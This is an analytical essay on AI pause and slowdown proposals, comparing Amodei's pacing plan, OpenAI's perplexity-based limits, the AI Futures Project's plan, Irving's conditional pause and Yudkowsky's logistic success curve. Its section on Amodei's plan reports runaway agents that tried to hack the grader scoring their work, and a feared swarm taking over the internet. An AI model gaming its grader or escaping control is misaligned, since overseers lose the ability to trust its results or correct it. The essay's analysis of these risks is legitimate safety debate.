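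In a later reply to his critics, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second choice is for the companies most concerned about alignment to work out a pause among themselves. He had also ranked a pause highest in *Towards The Autograntor* (Alexander, 2026), a post on automating decisions about charitable grants. To score good outcomes for AI safety, he gave a million points to the best one he could think of, a well-designed pause between the United States and China, and rated about eighty lesser achievements against it.

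The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the global pause Plan A. Plan C is what remains if Plan A fails. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who disapproves of Plan C, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies advance as fast as they can and reach very powerful, dangerous AI well before anyone else. They then work on making it safer and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them. Presumably they release it so that a safer system is in use before the careless companies' systems arrive.

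Using a lead for safety work instead of further progress is called burning it. The time this provides depends partly on whether the careful companies cooperate. Suppose two of them are six months ahead of the nearest careless company, and one of the two is a month ahead of the other. If they trust each other, both can stop improving their models and spend up to six months on safety. If they don't, the leader has one month before the other careful company passes it. A pause among the careful companies, Alexander's second choice, would therefore give them much more time than either would have alone.

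Alexander's fallback plan differs from the race to the top that Amodei describes, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. Alexander's plan fails if the developer has no lead. Amodei says that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI, and he adds in a footnote that it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead.

As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander's objection to SURA starts from his belief that Plan A probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. The people most likely to obey a call to stop are those who already worry about alignment. If they obey, the careful companies drop out, the careless ones continue, and nobody is left to carry out Plan C. Alexander thinks one should work for the global pause while also preparing for its failure, and that SURA sacrifices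 this preparation for the sake of the pause. He also believes that SURA makes the pause less likely.

This depends heavily on how much careful companies improve the odds of survival, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening and that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it does. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 50 per cent if careful companies are leading and 35 per cent if they are not. Humanity's overall chance is then 58 per cent. If the careful companies leave the race, the chance of a pause has to rise to about 42 per cent to keep the overall chance the same. Now suppose that alignment is about as hard as MIRI believes, so that careful companies raise the chance of survival without a pause only from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Their leaving is then worthwhile if it makes a pause two percentage points more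 likely.

Alexander acknowledges that SURA could be right under some combination of other assumptions. Alignment might be close to hopeless, at least under the conditions of Plan C. Racing towards superintelligence might be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. Racing might also use up time that people need, and resignations might help bring about a pause by alarming the public. He and Mowshowitz do not differ much on the merits of the fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best plan, that it may well fail, and that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would, on balance, help Plan C too, though he is unsure.

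Resignations matter to Alexander for much the same reason as stopping does. SURA tells the alignment researchers to leave along with everyone else, but a careful company that loses its most worried employees becomes less careful and still has the same chips. Resignations do little damage to Plan C if the company can easily hire equally worried replacements, but a lot if hardly anyone else has both the skill and the worry.

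Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander's conclusions do not hold for a pause that ends if rivals do not join it. Buterin, Pace and Mowshowitz object on moral grounds to racing at all.

### How a careful developer might help

A careful developer can lower the risk in several ways, and it might succeed at one while failing at the others. The simplest is to displace a less careful developer. If Anthropic gets engineers, customers and chips that would otherwise have gone to a careless company, a more careful company ends up with the strongest AI. CA23, an anonymous critic on LessWrong, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

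Backing the most careful developer works only if that company displaces a competitor. OpenAI and DeepMind kept operating after Anthropic opened, so the first effect was to add a competitor. It also has to matter who gets to powerful AI first. If any developer with such a system can cause the catastrophe, as in Bensinger's example of the fifty companies, a careful leader does not protect against a careless firm in fourth place. The leader would have to use its position to make the others less dangerous. Amodei expects something like this, since he counts well-directed AI among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly.

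A careful developer can also use its lead over competitors to reduce risk. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends this idea in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, though he says his views are independent of the sponsor. He argues that companies reduce risk by doing expensive things, such as monitoring a model more closely during training or waiting when something looks dangerous, and that they can afford these only if they are some way ahead and have some market power. In his view, if the leading companies paused now, those behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. If he is right, companies should save their lead for later rather than waste it now.

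The obvious difficulty is that the lead may be tiny. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use up, while Yudkowsky's 2017 standard called for two years. Amodei writes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used them for alignment. If CA23 is even roughly right, no developer can get that much time from its own lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants companies and governments to slow down together.

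A company with a longer lead would still have to know how long that lead was. Its rivals may keep their best models private, and if it tries to wait until the last possible moment without knowing when that is, it will release too early or too late. It would also have to prevent anyone from stealing the model while it waited, because a theft would end the lead immediately. And its managers would have to resist releasing early as they watched competitors close the gap week after week, while investors and staff watched too.

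Safety research on the strongest models is a third way a careful developer can help. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes right and wrong. For this research to help, a developer must set aside people and computing power for it, the findings must carry over to stronger models, and other developers must be able to learn the results. The research also must not advance capabilities more than safety.

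The claim about timing is a reason for researchers to have access to strong models, but not for their employer to build them. Universities cannot train frontier models, so outside researchers depend on developers for access. Anthropic has already committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. If such arrangements worked well at every company, safety researchers would have less need for a frontier company of their own. They may still prefer one, since a company can withdraw an outsider's access or ignore findings it does not care about.

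The race to the top is a fourth mechanism, and CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A norm spreads this way only if outsiders can see whether a company follows it and if somebody the company needs, such as a recruit or a customer, cares enough to go elsewhere. A published safety report meets both conditions fairly easily, but a decision to delay an internal model for three months is harder to see, and a rival that copied it would give up much more. The mechanism may therefore spread easy, visible practices well before it spreads those that make a company fall behind in the race. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission, but its rivals would have to do the same for a norm to take hold.

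Finally, a careful developer can inform the law. Legislators want to know what companies can actually do, and a successful company that asks for regulation is hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to the industry. CA23 describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy. But success also gives the company more to lose from a strict law, so this mechanism works only if the company presses for rules that would hurt it and legislators believe it is sincere.

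Anthropic's draft of a federal safety bill, which became public in October 2026, shows how backing the most careful developer can go wrong. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal government work, said staff had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see Anthropic's proposals in bill form. He said it left out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that everyone takes a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, and concluded that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he found unacceptable. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) added that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.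 The same draft would have surprised nobody if it had come from an ordinary trade association, so any damage came from giving legislators reason to think it was the most a careful company considered practical.

These mechanisms sometimes interfere with each other. A company that publishes its safety methods helps rivals copy them, but some of those methods also make models more useful, so publishing them shortens its lead. A company that gives up its lead by slowing down for safety work may lose the customers and prestige that make rivals copy it and legislators listen. A developer that deliberately stays slightly behind the frontier could still do much of the research and set some of the norms, but it would have no lead to use for safety work. Someone who wants to support a careful developer should therefore have some idea of which mechanism they are counting on.

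### What "backing" can mean

Backing a developer can mean working there, giving it money, praising it or declining to criticise it. An argument for one of these is often a poor argument for the others.

The case for working at a careful company is strongest for someone who will do safety research there that nobody else would do as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took such a job. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the written "constitution" that describes it. An engineer who makes the next model more capable adds to the company's lead but also speeds up the field, so that choice can be right only if the lead does more good than the acceleration does harm. Alexander rejects a blanket demand that people resign whatever their role, but that position is compatible with advising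 some of these engineers to leave.

People can work at a company without endorsing it. A September 2025 post on LessWrong, also carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), argued that safety researchers at AI companies who would prefer a ban on AGI should say so in public. A year later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, posted in support of him. Employees still have reasons to be careful about what they publish. Carlsmith said he spoke only for himself, but he had shown his post to Anthropic's communications staff first.

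Investors have less control over what they support than safety researchers do. A safety researcher can refuse to work on capabilities, but a frontier developer spends an investor's money on chips as well as on safety. Someone who wants to fund only safety research can often pay independent researchers instead. To justify investing in a developer, one has to believe that the company does good by growing, not only that its safety team does good work. Claude subscribers also give Anthropic money, though most probably just want the product.

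Funders can also pick the wrong company, or the right company at the wrong time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees soon left to found Anthropic, and he left the board in 2021. The choice was reasonable when he made it, since even Yudkowsky rated OpenAI's safety research well above DeepMind's in 2017. But while an employee can leave and a commentator can write a new post when the ranking changes, a funder cannot easily take money back.

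Praise requires less of a supporter than either and is easier to direct at a particular practice. The race to the top even depends on it. Amodei asks recruits to name the particular practice that made them choose Anthropic, so that other companies know what to copy. General praise like "I admire Anthropic" doesn't give them that information, and it encourages people to confuse being better than the other companies with being good enough. Mowshowitz keeps the two separate, writing that a company can be better than every alternative and still not good enough for the situation. He credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but still calls it inadequate.

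The mechanisms give the least support to sparing a developer from criticism. The argument for sparing one resembles Alexander's case against SURA. A company full of worried people takes criticism to heart, while a careless one ignores it, so critics may end up weakening only the company that listens. That seems a good reason to criticise the careless company more and to be accurate about the careful one. Alexander (2026) did something like the latter in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which defended both Anthropic and OpenAI against the charge that their warnings are a sales trick, partly because their leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Correcting a false accusation in this way is no reason to withhold accurate criticism.

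In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he is not sure whether it is right for a company to build a dangerous technology because it can do so more safely than its competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it necessary. Someone can think Anthropic should exist, or even work there, and still ask whether it is lobbying hard enough for a law that would stop every developer. Supporters who never ask such questions weaken the race to the top, because if Anthropic can drop a safeguard without losing their goodwill, its rivals have one less reason to keep their own.

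## Proposals to slow down or to pause on conditions

Many people in this debate take positions between backing one developer indefinitely and banning frontier development at once. In autumn 2026, Amodei wanted laws and agreements that would slow every company down. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree on limits that no model should pass until safeguards improved. The AI Futures Project wanted to stop research soon and offer China a deal. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, wanted one company to stop first and resume if nobody followed. They disagree about how much time alignment needs and about who should stop before anyone else has promised to.

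### Amodei's pacing plan

In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, but by September 2026 two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's runaway agents had also alarmed him. In the attacks known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, they sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

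Amodei's plan starts with each frontier developer giving outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without them, outsiders could hardly tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that evaluators from several organisations will see the same kind of data as the company's own risk assessors, and will track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

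Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some useful agreements are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls on China. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

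In November Amodei outlined a US law along these lines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes and discusses its provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Under Amodei's proposal, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that put the public at unacceptable risk.

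The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make their chips work more efficiently, which worries nobody. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any person understanding the process. To separate the two, he wants companies to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

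Amodei also departed from Anthropic's October draft bill. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points.

Anthropic also took two steps of its own. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days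 after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. The November steps are also unilateral slowdowns, though small ones. Amodei's position is that if other companies and governments do not join in, Anthropic will keep building with whatever precautions it can take, unless it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

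Nearly all of the plan rests on the graded view, since it assumes that tests, evaluators and a little more time each reduce the danger by a useful amount. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. But Amodei does agree with MIRI on one point. He writes that it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to let models build their successors without human involvement, so he judges every developer, including his own, unfit to pursue full self-improvement.

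### What the delays are worth

The AI Futures Project has modelled how far Anthropic's steps and the proposed law would postpone certain milestones. Lifland's post gives these median estimates.

| Measure | Assumption | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | "Dangerous capabilities" | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
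| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027, for every incremental improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027, for every incremental improvement | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Each number for the longer wait is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but he calls the assumption about the longer wait generous. Amodei's version would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make a series of small improvements without having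 to wait.

The six weeks probably shrink to two or three days because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model they start in January will be better than the one they would have started in November. A waiting period acts on the cycle of self-improvement itself. The researchers have to use an older model until the period ends, and the same thing happens again with the next generation.

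These estimates measure only the delay to capabilities, while Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than the two or three days of delay. Amodei also calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company may lose a large part of its lead in six weeks even if humanity gains hardly any extra time.

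The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of its model Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control. He meant this number to be generous and suspects that it is a gross overestimate. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, or less than three months, if nobody made any progress during them. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four weeks, about a third of his total, also suggests that he was generous, although the two estimates have different endpoints.

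Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei recommends the longer wait to everybody but will not adopt it alone, whereas Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, had already defended Amodei's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly, and 60 per cent when another company does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

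That is a better answer to people who want Anthropic to quit than to people who want it to wait longer. A company that waits 60 days stays in the race. But on the AI Futures Project's figures, such waits would set it back about two months by the time AI automates AI research, and the leading company may not be two months ahead. So Amodei has a competitive reason to want the law to require the longer wait. If Häggström is right that the plan will probably lead to extinction whoever wins, that reason has no force, because Anthropic's lead would do nobody any good.

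Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could know that the six-week delay was not for show, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of their training. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. Embedded evaluators would be a more reliable check.

### OpenAI's limits and the choice of a yardstick

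On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such limits need a measure of ability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a large body of text, so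 a better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI computes the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to about 47 per cent, which looks modest for such a difference in ability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, it is hard to decide where to set a limit.

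Pachocki began by publishing OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Next, each developer would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models to a specified standard. OpenAI has also shown some willingness to stop alone. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September it paused training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside body to check whether developers keep to the limits.

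Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and perplexity reflects those gains, while the usual measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone for this reason. Anthropic has since provided evidence for this by disclosing that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law begins to treat a developer as a frontier developer at that threshold.

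The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he raised three objections to limits based on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out these objections.

Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A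 limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have permitted nearly everything the company achieved in between.

A developer could also easily cheat by altering the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. Companies are hard to compare even if they are all honest, because each measures loss on its own private code and their models may divide text into tokens differently.

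Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone might make things more dangerous. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks a model is more likely to develop aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's further concern that developers could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train. Abilities would then presumably jump once developers were free to cross it.

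Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Two of these measures also depend on tests that each company would run on its own models, so they need outside checks too. Kaplan's post does discuss evaluators inside the companies.

OpenAI's proposal, like MIRI's position, includes a point at which development has to stop. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review*. But the proposal would let developers pass each limit in turn once they had improved their monitoring enough. MIRI would presumably object that no monitoring likely to exist soon would be good enough for the last limit. A developer that set its standards high enough to satisfy MIRI might never pass that limit, and the agreement would then amount to a halt.

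### The AI Futures Project: pause, then negotiate

Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One version they would accept, which they call Plan S, is MIRI's draft treaty. Only if the talks failed, and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened, would they resume. In that case they would develop AI as slowly as they could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well. They call this Plan B. (Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, groups it with other plans for a continuing race under the name Plan C.)

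They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter. Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, although he also writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even on his own figures, a slowdown by American companies alone would probably be too short. A longer one would require extending the lead with export controls, or reaching the agreement with China that he puts last.

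The AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities before their safeguards are ready. Blocking a model requires someone to decide whether it is too dangerous, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over such decisions. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own work.

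A deal with China would also need a way to verify that both sides were complying. The project's plan, *AI 2040*, starts by checking that chips run only approved models, which would suit a complete stop to training. Later checks on training itself would allow some of it to continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying almost entirely on the first, simpler kind of check.

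Much of this comes from MIRI's argument. The project wants nobody to build AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, and it does not expect any company to meet that standard soon. Its fallback, going slowly if negotiations fail, depends on the graded view because it makes sense only if a slower race is noticeably safer. The stages of the plan also conflict. If the United States is 9 months ahead and pauses for 6 months to negotiate while China does not slow down, only 3 months of its lead remain for Plan B. The pause therefore has to improve the chances of a deal enough to justify the lead lost if there is no deal.

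### Irving's conditional pause

Irving wants a single company to do something similar. He is the chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and previously worked at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the technical problem. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between them in August 2026, in which Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

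Under Irving's plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well. It moves the affected staff to alignment or product work. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and way of working, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. It invites other companies and governments to help improve the definition. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

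Irving published the proposal for a conditional pause in November 2026 as a reply to Alexander, whom he accused of attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause. Under a conditional pause, the company would not leave the race to careless rivals for good, as Alexander feared it would. It would keep its staff, customers and chips, and more of its people would work on alignment. If the pause failed, it could still carry out something like Alexander's fallback plan, though with a smaller lead.

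Whether a pause covers small experiments as well as training runs probably matters a great deal. Judging by the AI Futures Project's estimate for the pretraining delay, a company that stopped only its training runs might gain little time, although the announcement could still influence its rivals. Stopping the small experiments too would gain more time but leave the company further behind if its rivals kept going.

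Irving also thinks that Alexander oversimplifies the game theory. He argues that a promise to pause on conditions commits a company to acting later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. This counts against the view that a company will agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an outright one because it gives up less.

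His own plan has the same problem. Suppose Anthropic pauses, and two months later OpenAI postpones a training run but says the reason is a shortage of chips. Anthropic's managers then have to decide whether the pause is working. Investors will want them to conclude that it has failed, while the staff who pressed for it will want more time. Setting a deadline in advance avoids that argument, but a rival that knows the date can wait for it to pass. An open-ended pause gives rivals less to plan around, but it also leaves Anthropic's employees less sure when training will restart.

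Like MIRI, Irving is willing to stop frontier work before anyone knows how to align superintelligence, but he would have a company resume if no others joined the pause. Someone who accepted MIRI's estimate of the danger could hardly recommend that. His reason must be the graded view, on which a careful company at the frontier still improves humanity's chances. A company would also lose much less by pausing if he is right about alignment. It could give up two months, resume, and still do useful safety work with what remained of its lead, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it would only be rejoining a race that nobody survives.

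## Does more care lower the risk, or only above a threshold?

Amodei, Irving and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far to slow down, but they all expect a somewhat more careful developer to be somewhat safer. Yudkowsky expects that developer to fail almost as surely as a careless one. Both sides could agree on the curve that relates risk to care and still hold these views, because much of the dispute is about where today's developers are on that curve.

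### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue between Amber, who has invested in a start-up, and Coral, a computer security expert. The start-up is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with weak markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, has hardly thought about how somebody might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber wants Coral to give him some tips, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would do a lot of good.

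Coral answers that tips cannot do that. If the odds against Mr Topaz succeeding are a million to one, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, and his chance would still round to 0.0 per cent. She would gladly help a project that started with a 15 per cent chance, because help might raise that to 30 or even 80 per cent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take such a project to about 47 per cent.

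Yudkowsky thought DeepMind and OpenAI were near the floor of this curve in 2017. To see what that implies, give each project a made-up score for care, *a*, and suppose that

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − 10))

A project then has an even chance at a score of 10.

| Care score | Chance of success | Odds of success to failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 1 to 2,981 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1 to 1,097 | −7 |
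| 9 | 27% | 1 to 2.7 | −1 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds about 0.06 of a percentage point to the chance of success, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 23 points, roughly 400 times as much. Yet both steps multiply the odds by the same factor, *e*, or about 2.7. Each step therefore adds 1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With this formula the log-odds are *a* − 10, so their graph against *a* is a straight line.

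In a 2022 essay telling humanity to aim for a dignified death, Yudkowsky proposed judging people's efforts by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. Doubling a tiny chance of survival contributes one bit, even if the chance still rounds to 0%. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the goal of raising the log-odds and objected only that the talk of dying was demotivating.

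Log-odds are a good measure of how much someone has achieved, but the expected number of lives saved depends on the change in probability. Even at the floor, the gain of 0.06 of a percentage point would save about 4.6 million of the eight billion people alive, in expectation, so a company that could take the step with little effort should take it. But a campaigner who could use the same effort to raise the chance of a successful halt by a tenth of a percentage point would do more good.

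A small improvement is worth more if others will follow it. The step from 2 to 3 does little if the project stops there, but the project needs eight such steps to reach an even chance, and the early ones are as necessary as the later ones. So it matters whether organisations can keep improving. Coral thinks Mr Topaz can't, because people who lack a security mindset seldom notice that they lack it and are bad at recognising it in the experts they hire. A reader of the dialogue described a medical equipment company that did improve. It put a loyal insider in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences, and he eventually learned to tell which consultants were good. But this took years, and nobody was racing to release the product first.

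When a developer's chance of success is already near zero, carelessness also barely lowers it. Coral remarks that if a competitor frightened Mr Topaz into rushing, his chance might fall by a factor of ten, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". Someone who thinks every AI company's chance is that low has hardly any reason to care which one is ahead.

### Six requirements or several layers

Yudkowsky's standard requires a project to be adequate on all six of its dimensions, which makes a long flat stretch at the bottom of the curve more plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each dimension independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding up through the dangerous year after the first AGI. The chance that all six hold is 1.6 per cent. If the company raises one of them to 90 per cent, the total rises to only 2.8 per cent. If the other five are already at 90 per cent, the same improvement to the sixth raises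 the total from 30 per cent to 53 per cent, a gain about 19 times as large.

Under these assumptions, a company could spend years improving its board, its secrecy and its servers with little effect on the risk, then get most of the benefit from the last improvements. Improvements may also work against each other. Coral expects a secure product to take at least 50 per cent or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless one built with the same staff and tools, and she calls this a very optimistic minimum. An AI company that spends the extra time may lose the lead it needs under Yudkowsky's resources dimension.

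But the calculation does not produce a strict threshold. Each repair multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 regardless of order, so the early ones help too. The dimensions also probably aren't independent. For example, a company with a longer lead can tolerate slower alignment work, and limiting who knows its secrets reduces the number of people it has to guard.

Many safeguards back each other up, unlike links in a chain. Amodei argues that risk depends on how people build AI, and he mentions tests, monitoring and the willingness to hold a model back. Any one of these might catch a failure that the others missed. If each layer independently misses half of the dangerous actions, one layer lets through 50 per cent of them, two let through 25 per cent and three let through 12.5 per cent. In this case, the early improvements are the most valuable, and a developer with two layers is safer than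 a developer with one.

This argument for the graded view depends on the layers failing independently. They tend to do so when the failures are accidents, but not when something intelligent is looking for a way through all of them. This is why Coral insists that builders must make every exposed part of a system robust and cannot add security afterwards. So the answer depends partly on whether an AI that goes wrong will be more like a faulty machine or an intelligent attacker.

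### Not knowing where a developer stands

Nobody has measured where the curve rises, and this uncertainty favours the graded view. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a project needs a score of 10 for an even chance of success, but sees a 10 per cent chance that 4 would be enough. If 4 is right, raising *a* from 2 to 3 increases the chance of success from 12 to 27 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, the increase is about 1.5 percentage points. That is 27 times the gain expected by someone certain that 10 is needed, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that 4 is enough.

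The right number could also be 16, which would make the step practically worthless. But the step was already nearly worthless at 10, so this possibility does not cancel the effect. If the number is worse than 10, the step loses at most 0.06 of a point of value, while a better number can add 15 points.

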